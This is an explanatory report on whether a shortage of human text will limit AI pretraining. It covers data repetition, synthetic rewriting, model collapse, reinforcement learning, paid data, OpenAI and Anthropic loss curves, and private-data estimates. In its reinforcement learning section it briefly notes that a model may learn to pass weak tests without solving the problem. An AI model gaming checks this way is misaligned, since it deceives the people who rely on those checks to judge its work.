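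Researchers have tested simple repetition of good text at larger scales. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 20 billion parameters, trained on four passes over 570 billion tokens of high-quality web text, for a total of 2.3 trillion training tokens. The model had about 28 unique tokens per parameter, the same as the larger German model, which is further evidence that developers can use strict filters and a few repeats at this ratio. We can learn little from it about ensembles or very strong weight decay.

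Even the full fivefold gain would only postpone a shortage. The effective stock already includes an allowance for repetition, and the gain would come on top of it because Kim and colleagues' baseline also repeats its text. If training sets grew 2.4-fold a year, the fivefold gain would delay the shortage by just under two years. At the slower recent rate of 1.4-fold a year, the delay would be about five years. The 1.3-fold gain from masking would add three or four months at the faster rate.

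## Can generated or newly made data replace found human text?

Developers who run short of good text can also have a model rewrite existing text or write new text, let a model practise on problems that a computer can mark, or pay people to write and to record themselves at work. Rewriting is the most direct substitute for web text, and researchers have tested it the most thoroughly.

### Rewriting existing text

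The developer asks a generator, a model already trained to follow instructions, to restate a web page, perhaps as an encyclopedia article or a set of questions and answers. The developer then trains a new model on a mixture of rewrites and original text. The rewrites should add no facts. They put the page's facts in different words, usually without the clutter, so that the new model can't rely on memorising one sentence.

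In the largest controlled study, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. At the larger data budgets, models trained on one-third rewrites and two-thirds ordinary web text needed 5 to 10 times fewer tokens to reach the same loss as models trained on web text alone. Training on rewrites alone was no faster than training on web text. The original text was unfiltered Common Crawl, so some of the gain probably came from cleaning up bad pages, which a filter could also have done.

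Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, started from text that had already passed a strict quality filter. They trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens and averaged their scores on 12 tests. A model trained on DCLM-Baseline, the best ordinary dataset they tried, scored 13.77. The format of the rewrites mattered a lot:

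| Pages rewritten as | Rewrites only | Half rewrites, half original text |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables with a question | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Lists of common questions | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

Both studies found that mixing in human text helped, but the best proportions differed. Kang and colleagues' best mixtures contained about 30% rewrites, although they tested few shares between 20% and 50%. Niklaus and colleagues got their best scores with 60% to 80% rewrites. The results probably differ because Kang and colleagues measured the loss on ordinary human text, while Niklaus and colleagues used tests made up largely of questions, which their rewrites resemble. Niklaus and colleagues warn against mistaking a match in format for better data. Their rewrites improved reading comprehension most and did worse than ordinary text on HellaSwag,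 a test of choosing a sensible ending to an everyday description.

The generator doesn't need to be large. In Niklaus and colleagues' tests, increasing its size beyond about 1 billion parameters brought little or no benefit, and Kang and colleagues found that a generator with 70 billion parameters did no better than one with 8 billion. Varied output seems to matter more than following instructions closely. One small generator, Qwen3, followed the instructions for writing mathematics problems every time but began thousands of them the same way. Another, SmolLM2, gave a complete solution only 68% of the time, yet models learned more from its output.

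Small generators also make rewriting cheap. Niklaus and colleagues produced 486 billion tokens using about 14,700 hours of H100 chip time. At a rental price of $3 an hour per chip, a trillion tokens would cost about $90,000.

Rewriting could also enlarge the stock of usable text by improving pages that a filter would discard. A model trained only on the strictly filtered text scored 11.82. Replacing half of that text with rewrites of very poor pages raised the score to 12.99.

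### How much it adds when text is scarce

Most of these experiments did not use up the available human text. A developer that has already trained on all of its human text would benefit from rewriting it only if training on the rewritten version improved the model more than training on the original again.

*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* tests this with 200 million tokens of web text and a 300-million-parameter model whose training already used the best number of passes over the data and strong weight decay. Adding 32 rewrites of every document lowered the model's loss on ordinary web text from 3.55 to 3.41, the same reduction that 1.48 times as much human text would have given. More rewrites would probably have helped little, since the gains had nearly levelled off.

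Joining all the rewrites of a document to the original in one long "megadoc" raised the gain further, to 1.64 times. The best method split each document into pieces and had the generator write the reasoning that leads from one piece to the next. The gain reached 1.80 times and had not clearly levelled off, but this method also gives the generator more room to add knowledge that isn't in the original document.

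Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, report much larger gains from a generator that adapts to the model being trained. Whenever the model stops improving, they retrain the generator with rewards for writing clearly, staying faithful to the original document, and covering what the model hasn't learned. The generator then rewrites the whole collection again, and they add the new versions to the old ones.

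In one study, models of 400 million to 2 billion parameters trained on a tenth of the text that compute-optimal training calls for. The study's method was worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as many fresh tokens as repetition alone. With only 4 billion tokens of human text, the 2-billion-parameter model averaged 58.6% on nine tests, compared with 57.8% for the same model trained on 70 billion different human tokens.

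Test scores again overstate how well the rewrites work. The reward for useful content used a collection of worked tasks, which resembles a test more than web text does. Even so, the model trained on 70 billion human tokens still beat the rewrites on HellaSwag, 56.5% to 53.9%. The gain of 1.5 to 1.8 times, measured by loss on web text, is therefore the safer guide to how well rewriting replaces web text in general. The higher figures apply better to answering questions about facts in the text.

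Yu and Xiong's method lost about half of its advantage over repetition when they left out the reward for faithfulness to the source. Before training, only 35% of the generator's question-and-answer rewrites were faithful. Training raised this to 96%.

Evidence is mixed on whether rewritten text helps larger models more. Kang and colleagues found rewrites less helpful as models grew, while the megadoc researchers found them more helpful to a model five times as large. This may be because the first study had plenty of human text and the second had very little, and a large model gains most from seeing text in new forms when text is scarce. Nobody has published a controlled test of this with trillions of tokens of human text.

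### What developers do in practice

Developers train on rewritten text anyway. Rewritten web pages made up about 6.5 trillion of Trinity Large's synthetic tokens, according to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*. *KORMo* (2025), on an open Korean and English model, lists a total of 3.46 trillion tokens, including a trillion tokens of model-written text from Nemotron-CC. SK Telecom used stronger open models to generate new text for A.X K2, and *A.X K2 Technical Report* also describes a larger share of software projects and records of models using tools. For code, *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes adding summaries, tests, reviews and translations between programming languages to human-written files.

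*BeyondWeb* (2025), by the data company DatologyAI, lists Kimi K2, Qwen2.5, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose developers have reported substantial use of rewriting or gains from it. DatologyAI sells such data, so it has an interest in the result, but it also found that asking a generator to continue half of each passage did no better than using the other half of the human text. DatologyAI's designed mixture of formats raised the average score from 46.2% to 50.4%. Over a trillion-token training run, the gains lasted only if the rewrites were varied.

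Microsoft AI avoided model-written text in pretraining because it wanted its model to learn from people rather than imitate other models. Its results show that a developer with enough good human text still doesn't need to add text rewritten by models.

### Text from scratch and model collapse

A generator can also write from just a topic or a few keywords, without a source document. The content then comes entirely from what the generator learned in training, so its mistakes and gaps in knowledge carry over into the text.

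In 2023, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described model collapse, in which each model trains on text written by the previous one and the text grows narrower and less accurate. Suppose a fact appears in one of every million documents and each model writes a million documents for the next. Even if every model reproduces frequencies perfectly on average, there is a 37% chance that no document in the first batch mentions the fact. Once the fact disappears, later models can't recover it. The chance of loss rises to about 73% after five rounds and 84% after ten. Real models also make errors, which their successors learn as if they were true.

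Keeping the human data prevents most of this. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed why in 2024, using a simple statistical model called linear regression. If each round's data replaces the last, every round adds the same expected error, v, and after n rounds the total is nv. If the data accumulates, the nth batch makes up only 1/n of the training set, and its contribution to the squared error shrinks to v/n². The total is then

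v × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …)

which never exceeds about 1.64v, however many rounds follow. Their experiments with language models showed the same contrast.

More recent work suggests that the kind of text matters too. Kang and colleagues had a generator write textbook chapters from keywords. Training on these chapters alone, or on a mixture with two-thirds textbooks, gave a notably higher loss than training on web text. A mixture with one-third textbooks did better than web text after about 20 billion tokens, but small models did best with less than 5% textbooks. Rewritten web pages caused no such damage, which contradicts some theoretical work predicting that even 1% of synthetic text would do harm.

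Kang and colleagues trained all their models on a single round of generated text, so their study can't rule out slow damage over many rounds. Yu and Xiong ran several rounds. When they discarded each round's rewrites before generating the next, the rewrites' advantage over repetition fell by more than a quarter. Even their faithful rewrites were slightly more predictable than human text.

AI text on the web mostly adds to human text rather than replacing it, because archives keep the older human pages. Developers can reduce the risk further by filtering new pages. But AI text on the web isn't labelled, and developers can't control its proportion as precisely as in an experiment.

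SYNTH is an extreme case, a training set generated from only 50,000 Wikipedia articles. *It's All Training* (2026) reports that a 600-million-parameter model trained on SYNTH answered questions without any further training, and that a similar model trained on web text still trailed it by more than ten points after further training. Niklaus and colleagues tested an earlier release of SYNTH and found that it did worse than web text, scoring 10.03 against 13.77. Their tests had the model complete a text, while SYNTH is designed to teach models to answer questions. Such a narrow source can evidently train a small model for particular uses, but it can't supply facts missing from both the articles and the model that generated the data.

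### Is synthetic data only a compressed copy?

Trask and Strahm argue in *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI* that the real shortage is access to private data, and they dismiss synthetic data as "merely a compressed form of the data it is derived from". The data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory, seems to support them, because it shows that processing data can't add information about the world. If a generator has had no access to a hospital's records, its output can't reveal what happened to the patients, however much text it produces.

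However, the theorem assumes a reader with unlimited computing power, and real models don't extract everything their data implies. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a measure, called epiplexity, of the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract. Its clearest example is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go beyond human level by playing against itself. The rules of each game fit on a page and determine which strategies win, but AlphaZero had to compute those strategies because no player could find them just by reading the rules.

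Rewriting can help for the same reason even when it adds no facts. The megadoc paper cites an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B got better at recalling facts by training on its own rewrites. The facts were already in its training text, but the model had not fully learned them.

A checker can add more, depending on what its results are based on. A laboratory experiment, a sensor or a customer can provide facts about the world that were not in the source, which are new information even under the strict theorem. A proof checker or a calculator gives only what follows from known rules, but the answer may be new to every model and every person. A second language model trained on the same text adds the least, and it may approve the first model's mistakes because it makes the same ones.

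Trask and Strahm are therefore right that generated text can't replace unseen records, but wrong to treat it as a copy from which a model can learn nothing more. A model can learn much more from synthetic data about mathematics, where the rules determine the answer, than about last year's crop yields.

### Learning from tasks with checkable answers

In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem several times, a checking program marks each attempt, and the training software makes the better attempts more likely. Suppose two of eight attempts are right. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.25. The software strengthens each right attempt in proportion to 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and weakens each wrong one in proportion to 0.25. Because the training signal comes from comparing the model's own attempts, people have to provide a problem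 and a way to mark it, but not a worked solution.

A model learns nothing from this method when all its attempts at a problem get the same mark. A right-or-wrong mark carries the most information, one bit, when the model succeeds half the time. At one success in eight attempts, it carries 0.54 bits on average, and at one in a thousand, only 0.01. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves only some of the time, and harder ones as it improves.

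Generated data suits mathematics and programming best because a program can check the results, whereas no such check exists for a legal argument or a novel. The program can compare a final number with the known answer, check a formal proof line by line, or run code against a set of tests. These checks take little enough computation to repeat millions of times, and they are hard to pass with a wrong answer, although a model may learn to pass weak tests without solving the problem.

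Microsoft AI used this approach to train MAI-Thinking-1 without text from other models. It started reinforcement learning with a model that had not been trained on worked reasoning written by a model. Scores kept rising over thousands of training steps, and the finished model solved 97% of the problems in AIME 2025, a hard American school mathematics competition, and 53% of the software tasks in SWE-Bench Pro.

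Reinforcement learning adds to what a model learns from human text but doesn't replace it, because a model must sometimes succeed at a task before it can learn from success. The coding-tool company Cursor built its Composer 2 model by training Kimi K2.5 on much more code before starting reinforcement learning. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) shows that, in a trial on a smaller model, more of this code training led to better results from reinforcement learning.

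By 2026, developers had extended reinforcement learning well beyond mathematics and short programs, but with weaker checks. Microsoft trained one specialist model for science and mathematics, another for long software tasks and tool use, and a third for helpfulness and safety, then combined them. The third learned from signals of human preference and safety. Moonshot had already had Kimi K2 grade its own open-ended answers against written criteria. Such criteria can cover almost any subject, but the grader is still a language model and has the blind spots described above. Gains are still most reliable where a computer, an experiment or a later event can show whether an answer is right.

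### Paying people for new data

People can supply data that neither the web nor a checker can provide, but they can't realistically match the scale of the web. Epoch AI calculates that 10 million people typing full time would produce about 70 trillion words a year. That is nearly 90 trillion tokens, close to the middle estimate of all the good, unique text on the indexed web.

This calculation is generous because it assumes each person types 7 million words a year, which takes eight hours a day, every day, at 40 words a minute without pausing to think. At $10 an hour for 2,000 hours each, wages alone would come to $200 billion. If each person instead finished 1,000 careful words on each of 250 working days, the total would be about 3 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of Qwen3's training set.

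Commissioned data is therefore useful only where a small amount has a large effect. Trask and Strahm describe hired workers' contributions as incremental, costly and limited in scale. Yet their list of the biggest leaps in AI includes InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model for following instructions, which depended on about 40 contractors. People preferred answers from its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The contractors showed the model how to use what it had already learned, rather than teaching it many new facts.

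Paid experts can have a similar effect in reinforcement learning. A chemist's essay adds a few thousand tokens, but a model can attempt a hard problem written by a chemist thousands of times if it comes with a reliable answer. Experts can also write the marking criteria for work that a program can't judge.

The web is full of finished reports and programs but rarely shows the searches, false starts and corrections behind them. Screen recordings of people at work can capture these steps, which a model needs to do the whole job. Developers publish little about how much of this data they buy or how much it helps.

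Training robots depends even more on new recordings, because text barely describes how hands move. Ego4D, a research collection released in 2022, holds about 3,670 hours of video from cameras that people wore during everyday activities. YouTube receives that much video in about seven minutes, but little of it shows a task from the worker's own viewpoint. Even first-person video doesn't record how hard a hand grips or what commands would move a robot's joints, so developers combine it with demonstrations on real robots.

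### What other kinds of data add to language

The web's images and video may hold more tokens than its text, but they seem much less useful for training a language model. Finzi and colleagues note that training on text has helped models control robots, prove theorems and forecast time series, while training on images hasn't brought similarly broad benefits. In their experiments, text had the most learnable structure, followed by chess games and then small images. More than 99% of the information in the images was unpredictable detail, such as the exact value of each pixel.

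Those experiments used models of up to 160 million parameters. An estimate for a trillion tokens and roughly the compute of Llama 3 70B gave the same ranking, with text first. Converting images into coarser codes that drop some pixel detail raised their learnable structure considerably. Video had less learnable structure than images of the same resolution, probably because consecutive frames are so similar. Epiplexity measures how much structure a model can learn, not whether that structure helps with language. Images can still teach a model what things look like, and videos can contain spoken language.

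The evidence for transfer is stronger for program code. Muennighoff and colleagues, cited by Villalobos and colleagues, found that repeating text and including more code can make up for losing as much as 75% of a text budget. Developers have already captured much of this gain, as the large share of code in Microsoft's training run shows.

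## Has a shortage of data slowed AI so far?

OpenAI's pretraining improved very little between early 2023 and the end of 2025. Other explanations fit those years better than a shortage of data does, although a shortage would look roughly similar. Pretraining has improved quickly since then.

### What the predictions claimed

In 2023, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the chance that AI scaling would stall for lack of data at 10%. Continued progress is only weak evidence for or against that estimate, since Amodei thought progress was more likely than a stall.

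Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI, went further in a conference talk in December 2024: "We've achieved peak data and there'll be no more." He argued that pretraining as people know it will end because computing power keeps growing while there is only one internet. He gave no date, but named AI agents, synthetic data and more computation when a model is used as possible successors.

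In January 2025 Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, said that in 2024 AI companies had exhausted "the cumulative sum of human knowledge" for training. He saw synthetic data as the only way to add more.

Taken literally, Musk's claim was wrong. Microsoft left at least 3.6 trillion tokens of general web text unused when it trained MAI-Thinking-1, and that counts only the text it had collected. Sutskever was roughly right about the supply, since public text grows by only a few per cent a year. But a nearly fixed supply limits progress only once developers have used most of it and can't make up for the lack of new text. If that had happened by the end of 2024, later models should have gained less and less from pretraining.

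### The loss records

Outsiders could not check this at the leading laboratories until November 22, 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). It reports the losses of OpenAI's base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further, back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI calls this loss log-perplexity.

The test text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. OpenAI staff quoted in *GPT 4.5* called this code their best test because they know it isn't on the internet, so a model can't have memorised it.

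overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values. The last column converts each loss into the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gave to the correct token:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| A 2026 model that produced major results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
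| Range in which OpenAI expects further new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

These numbers are far below the floor of about 1.8 estimated for general text because code is much easier to predict, so the two scales are not comparable.

Progress between those points was uneven. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3 and was very large by GPT-6.2.

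METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's losses, leaving out one internal model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The exact ratio depends on the fit, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten.

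The slower rate is an average over a sharp drop and the long flat stretch that followed. GPT-4's loss was 0.08 below GPT-3.5's, a drop that would take more than three and a half years at 0.022 a year. Loss fell very little between GPT-4's release and the start of 2026.

Anthropic published its own curve on December 4, 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Its loss also fell over time. According to Techkoll, METR thinks that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling during the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The companies used different test texts, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared.

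### Why OpenAI's curve flattened and then fell

The difference between OpenAI and Anthropic is the best evidence against a general shortage in those years. Both could collect data from the same public web, so if it had run out, Anthropic's loss should have levelled off too, unless Anthropic had a large source of data that OpenAI lacked or had used much less of the web than OpenAI had.

GPT-4.5 supports the same conclusion. OpenAI staff quoted in *GPT 4.5* said that each full version number stood for about 100 times more scale, so the half step to GPT-4.5 would be about ten times more. The model came out in February 2025, two months after Sutskever's talk, and Mowshowitz notes that its loss was similar to that of GPT-5.5, a model from 2026. OpenAI could therefore still lower the loss with a larger training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI then used less compute for GPT-5, so some of the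 flat stretch reflects what OpenAI chose to build.

Another possibility is that OpenAI tried to scale up pretraining and failed for technical reasons. In *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that the company failed for two years, then fixed the problems and applied all the research it had accumulated in that time at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model codenamed Spud, which became GPT-5.5, as the result of two years of research. Spud dates from around March 2026, close to the bend in METR's fit. By then OpenAI had more computing power than its earlier runs had used, so it could have scaled up several times in quick succession.

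This is the most convincing single explanation of OpenAI's record because it accounts for both the flat stretch and the sudden fall. But it relies on public hints, and it doesn't explain why Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026. Something common to both companies may have contributed.

A burst of growth in compute after a pause could explain the bend. Steady growth would not produce one by itself, because under the usual loss formula each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before. OpenAI has not published the compute behind each model, so outsiders cannot separate the effect of larger runs from that of better methods. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same chart with compute in place of dates.

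AI help with research fits the timing of the bend less well. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) discusses OpenAI figures showing that its researchers' use of AI coding tools rose by about 900% from July to November 2026. The bend came in February, before this rise, and the work behind those models was done earlier still. The number of experiments per researcher also nearly levelled out while AI use was rising rapidly. AI tools were already useful before July, so they may have helped somewhat, and they could matter more from now on. Pachocki thinks many advances in pretraining could conceivably come in quick succession as soon as 2027.

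Better data and better algorithms probably contributed too, but the laboratories disclose almost nothing about either. Yann Dubois, who helps lead a team working on later training at OpenAI, admitted in an interview (The Transcript Desk, *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*) to having thought about two years earlier that pretraining was starting to hit a wall. By 2026 Dubois thought that the field had not quite reached the "data wall" and that companies had found various ways round the scarcity of web data, but declined to describe OpenAI's. If those ways include synthetic or bought data, the shortage changed what developers do, even though it didn't stop them.

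### The trouble with testing on code

All of OpenAI's published figures are for code, which may be the kind of text least affected by a shortage. Programmers and AI tools produce it quickly, computers can check it, and models can train on the same code repeatedly with little harm. Code is not abundant for every purpose, since even Microsoft repeated code in its training data. But an AI developer short of code has more ways to get or make it than one short of good history books or Chinese legal writing.

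Models have also had more room to improve on code than on general text. According to the refitted loss formula, Chinchilla's loss on its training text was only about 0.16 above the lowest that any model could reach. The loss of OpenAI's models on the company's own code has fallen by 0.23 since GPT-3.5, a model from the same period as Chinchilla. If the formula is right, a fall that large would be impossible on Chinchilla's text, so the loss on general text may not have fallen as much.

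A change in the mix of training text could also explain part of the fall. If OpenAI trained its newer models on a larger share of code, they would get better at predicting code even if they learned no more about anything else. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this concern soon after OpenAI published its chart.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the losses of 19 open models on web text, code and a mixture of other material. The models had 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and all the text was written after their training data ended. Losses on the three kinds of text were strongly correlated, so models that predict code well generally predict web text well too. OpenAI's newer models are therefore unlikely to have improved only at code. They could still have improved much more at code than elsewhere, because two measures can be strongly correlated while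 one moves three times as far as the other.

A change of tokeniser might also distort the flat stretch. OpenAI adopted a tokeniser with about twice the vocabulary for GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published losses may not correct for it. A larger vocabulary usually makes tokens longer, and longer tokens are harder to predict. If tokens became 3% longer on this code, a model as good as GPT-4 would score 0.94 instead of 0.91. That would hide more than a year of progress at METR's slower rate. The new tokeniser wouldn't explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenisers again. The test sample is also small, so minor differences between models are unreliable.

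### How much progress has come from better data

Outsiders can't tell how much of OpenAI's recent gains came from data and how much from methods, but Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated the two for public research at a small scale. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public collection of text and an open recipe for building and training a model. The collections ranged from OpenWebText (about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit) to Ultra-FineWeb, which is much larger and more carefully filtered, and the recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. They then trained models on combinations of recipes and collections, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP for each model.

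Loss is not a fair way to compare models trained on different text, so Patel and Han used the average score on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text improved scores as much as using 12.0 times the compute would have, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe improved them as much as using 3.7 times the compute. The two gains were largely independent, and adding the effects of recipe and text explained 88% of the variation in scores.

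The gains from better data and better recipes multiply to a factor of about 44 over six years, or 1.9 a year. Recipes alone would have given a factor of about 1.24 a year. If training compute grows fivefold a year, losing all further improvement in data, the largest source of efficiency gains, would cut the yearly growth of "effective" compute from a factor of about 9.4 to 6.2. Patel and Han say developers can filter a fixed body of text only so well, so the main driver of pretraining progress would stall if synthetic data couldn't extend that text. They did not test synthetic data and say they have no particular reason to expect it to fail.

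Their experiment mainly measured the quality of text rather than its quantity. A compute-optimal run of 10¹⁹ FLOP uses about 6 billion tokens, so even the 2019 collection was large enough for a single pass. The result therefore concerns a shortage of good text and offers little evidence about what happens once a developer has used all the good text there is.

The twelvefold figure comes from small models and may not hold for large ones. The largest known training run, Grok 4's, used about 50 million times as much compute. Experiments by Mohri and colleagues suggested that poor text crowds out useful text in a small model, while a large one can absorb both. The tests probably also favour the newer collections, because modern filters often select educational pages and many of the tests resemble school exams.

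Recipes may also matter more at large scale than they did here. Patel and Han argue that better architectures helped mainly by making large runs possible, because they kept training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Most of these problems don't arise when a model is trained with only 10¹⁹ FLOP. gw's account of OpenAI's failed runs, if correct, shows how serious they can be at larger scales.

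### What a real shortage would look like

A shortage would be hard to see at first. In the earlier calculation with 400 trillion tokens, after the first tenfold increase in compute, a developer whose supply of text had stopped growing had a loss only 0.0007 higher than one whose supply kept growing. That gap is far too small to show up in records like OpenAI's, where the loss has lately been falling by 0.156 a year. Even after three tenfold increases, the gap is only 0.0044. The published curves show that pretraining progress on code hasn't suddenly stopped, but a shortage could still be in its early stages.

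More detailed records of training runs could make a data shortage visible sooner. Each increase in compute would reduce loss by less than the trend from earlier runs predicted, and the shortfall would grow. Larger models should fall short of the trend first, because Xu and colleagues found that a lack of text harms them more. As developers repeated more of their data, the loss on training text would also keep falling while the loss on unseen text levelled off.

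A slowdown caused by a data shortage should also vary by subject and language. If mathematics or Chinese text ran short while English web text did not, the loss on the scarce kind would flatten first. A technical failure like the one gw describes would be more likely to hurt performance on every kind of text at once. The laboratories could test this by publishing losses on several fixed samples, along with the compute and number of unique tokens used to train each model.

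### Could later training hide it?

Most people judge AI by what finished models can do, and reinforcement learning can improve that without lowering the pretraining loss. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Techkoll reports that Kaplan saw large-scale reinforcement learning at Anthropic bring big gains in ability with almost no change in loss.

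OpenAI's products improved faster than before during the years when its pretraining was nearly flat. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of posts begun in 2024 by a pseudonymous writer, traces the company's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. The scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025. Such scores alone would not have revealed that OpenAI's base models had barely improved.

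Ivanov estimated how fast AI would progress if pretraining stopped improving. Among the 19 open reasoning models, capability at a fixed loss rose by 6.9 points a year on the same index, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. Progress without pretraining gains would therefore be about 52% as fast, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. The models cover only 18 months, and the estimate may not apply to closed laboratories. Over a longer period, reinforcement learning might also slow down without better base models.

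If the estimate is about right, a complete stall in pretraining would reduce progress by 6.4 points a year. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3, if it is on the same scale, would make up for more than three years of that loss. Another new method with a similar gain could therefore hide a serious data shortage for a long time.

Pretraining can also improve faster without a matching change in capability indices. Techkoll reports that METR found no change in the trend of these indices to match the faster fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026. METR tentatively suggests that models also differ in how well they use longer answers, so an index that doesn't limit answer length can rise or lag for reasons unrelated to pretraining.

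Tests that reinforcement learning has not targeted are a better place to look for a hidden data shortage. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on other measures around the arrival of reasoning models but continued at a constant rate on WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions. If pretraining stalled for lack of data, scores on tests like this should flatten well before scores on more popular measures.

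## How much private and dormant data is there, and what would it add?

Private text probably amounts to a few quadrillion tokens, several times as much as the indexed web. If training sets kept growing at their historical rate, using all of it would delay running out of data by only one to three years. The better reason to want private data is that it records things people rarely publish, such as illnesses, payments and the steps of ordinary work.

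### A million times more data, or a billion?

Trask and Strahm argue that AI developers face an access problem rather than a shortage. The largest training set they could find a size for was the one behind Llama 4 Behemoth. They convert its 30 trillion tokens to 180 terabytes (TB), at 6 bytes per token, which would fit on a few dozen hard drives. They then estimate that the world's people, companies and governments have digitised 180 to 200 zettabytes (ZB). A zettabyte is a billion terabytes, so

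180 ZB ÷ 180 TB = 1 billion

Trask and Strahm write "a million times" in their title but "a billion times" when they compare the total with the training data of GPT-4 and other models. They don't explain the difference, though the title would be right if developers could use a thousandth of the total.

The figure for training data is sound. Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens would be 216 TB by the same conversion, so later disclosures hardly change the ratio of training data to the world's data. The figure for the world's data is much less reliable.

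### What the zettabytes count

The number 180 matches a projection by the market research firm IDC. In *Data Creation and Replication Will Grow at a Faster Rate* (2021), IDC estimated the world's data at 64.2 ZB for 2020 and expected it to grow 23% a year, which gives 181 ZB for 2025. The data portal Statista repeats the projection as "more than 180 zettabytes" and says it covers data that people and machines create, capture, copy and consume.

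IDC estimates such totals from the number of devices in use, in more than 70 categories, and the amount of data each kind creates, captures or copies in a year (Reinsel, Gantz and Rydning, 2018, *The Digitization of the World*). The categories include digital television, films, video games, phone calls and surveillance cameras. In 2018, IDC expected a total of 175 ZB for 2025, with more than 90 ZB coming from connected devices such as sensors. The total therefore measures one year's flow of data, including copies, rather than the amount anyone keeps.

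IDC found that less than 2% of the data from 2020 was kept into 2021. The world's storage could hold 6.7 ZB in 2020, and at IDC's expected growth of 19.2% a year it would hold about 16 ZB in 2025. Trask and Strahm also cite a forecast sponsored by the backup company Arcserve, *The World Will Store 200 Zettabytes Of Data By 2025* (Morgan, 2020). That is more than ten times the capacity implied by IDC's figures.

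Only a tenth of the data that flowed in 2025 was original, according to IDC's chief executive (Larini, 2026). Larini's *Flying Blind in a 17 PB/s Data Storm* puts the actual flow at 6.9 million gigabytes a second, or about 218 ZB over the year, slightly above the old projection.

| What one counts | Size | Multiple of 180 TB |
|---|---|---|
| Data created or copied in 2025 | 180 ZB | 1 billion |
| All storage capacity in 2025 | 16 ZB | 90 million |
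| Data from 2025 that survives a year, at 2% | 3.6 ZB | 20 million |
| Original data within that, at one tenth | 0.36 ZB | 2 million |

The last row assumes that copies are as common in the data people keep as in the data they discard. If so, the million in the title is a reasonable ratio of stored bytes, although Trask and Strahm don't derive it this way.

Bytes are a poor measure of what a model can learn. An hour of high-definition video takes up roughly 2 gigabytes, about 30,000 times as much as a transcript of an hour's speech, which takes up about 65 kilobytes. A hospital executive told Reinsel and colleagues that an MRI scan of a head used to have 2,000 images and now has over 20,000. The extra images show the same head in finer detail.

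Health care shows how large the gap can be. According to Reinsel and colleagues, the industry generated about 1.2 billion terabytes of data in 2018. A research dataset described below covers the diagnoses, prescriptions, test results and procedures of 118 million patients over 13 years. At 4 bytes per token, the dataset would take up about 0.6 terabytes.

### How much private text there is

Villalobos and colleagues estimated private text in tokens, so their estimate is easier to compare with the stock of public text. They began with four large platforms. Facebook has about 3 billion users, who on average write one post and five comments a month. At 60 tokens per post and 26 per comment, that comes to about 7 trillion tokens a year, which they rounded up to 10 trillion, or 100 trillion over ten years.

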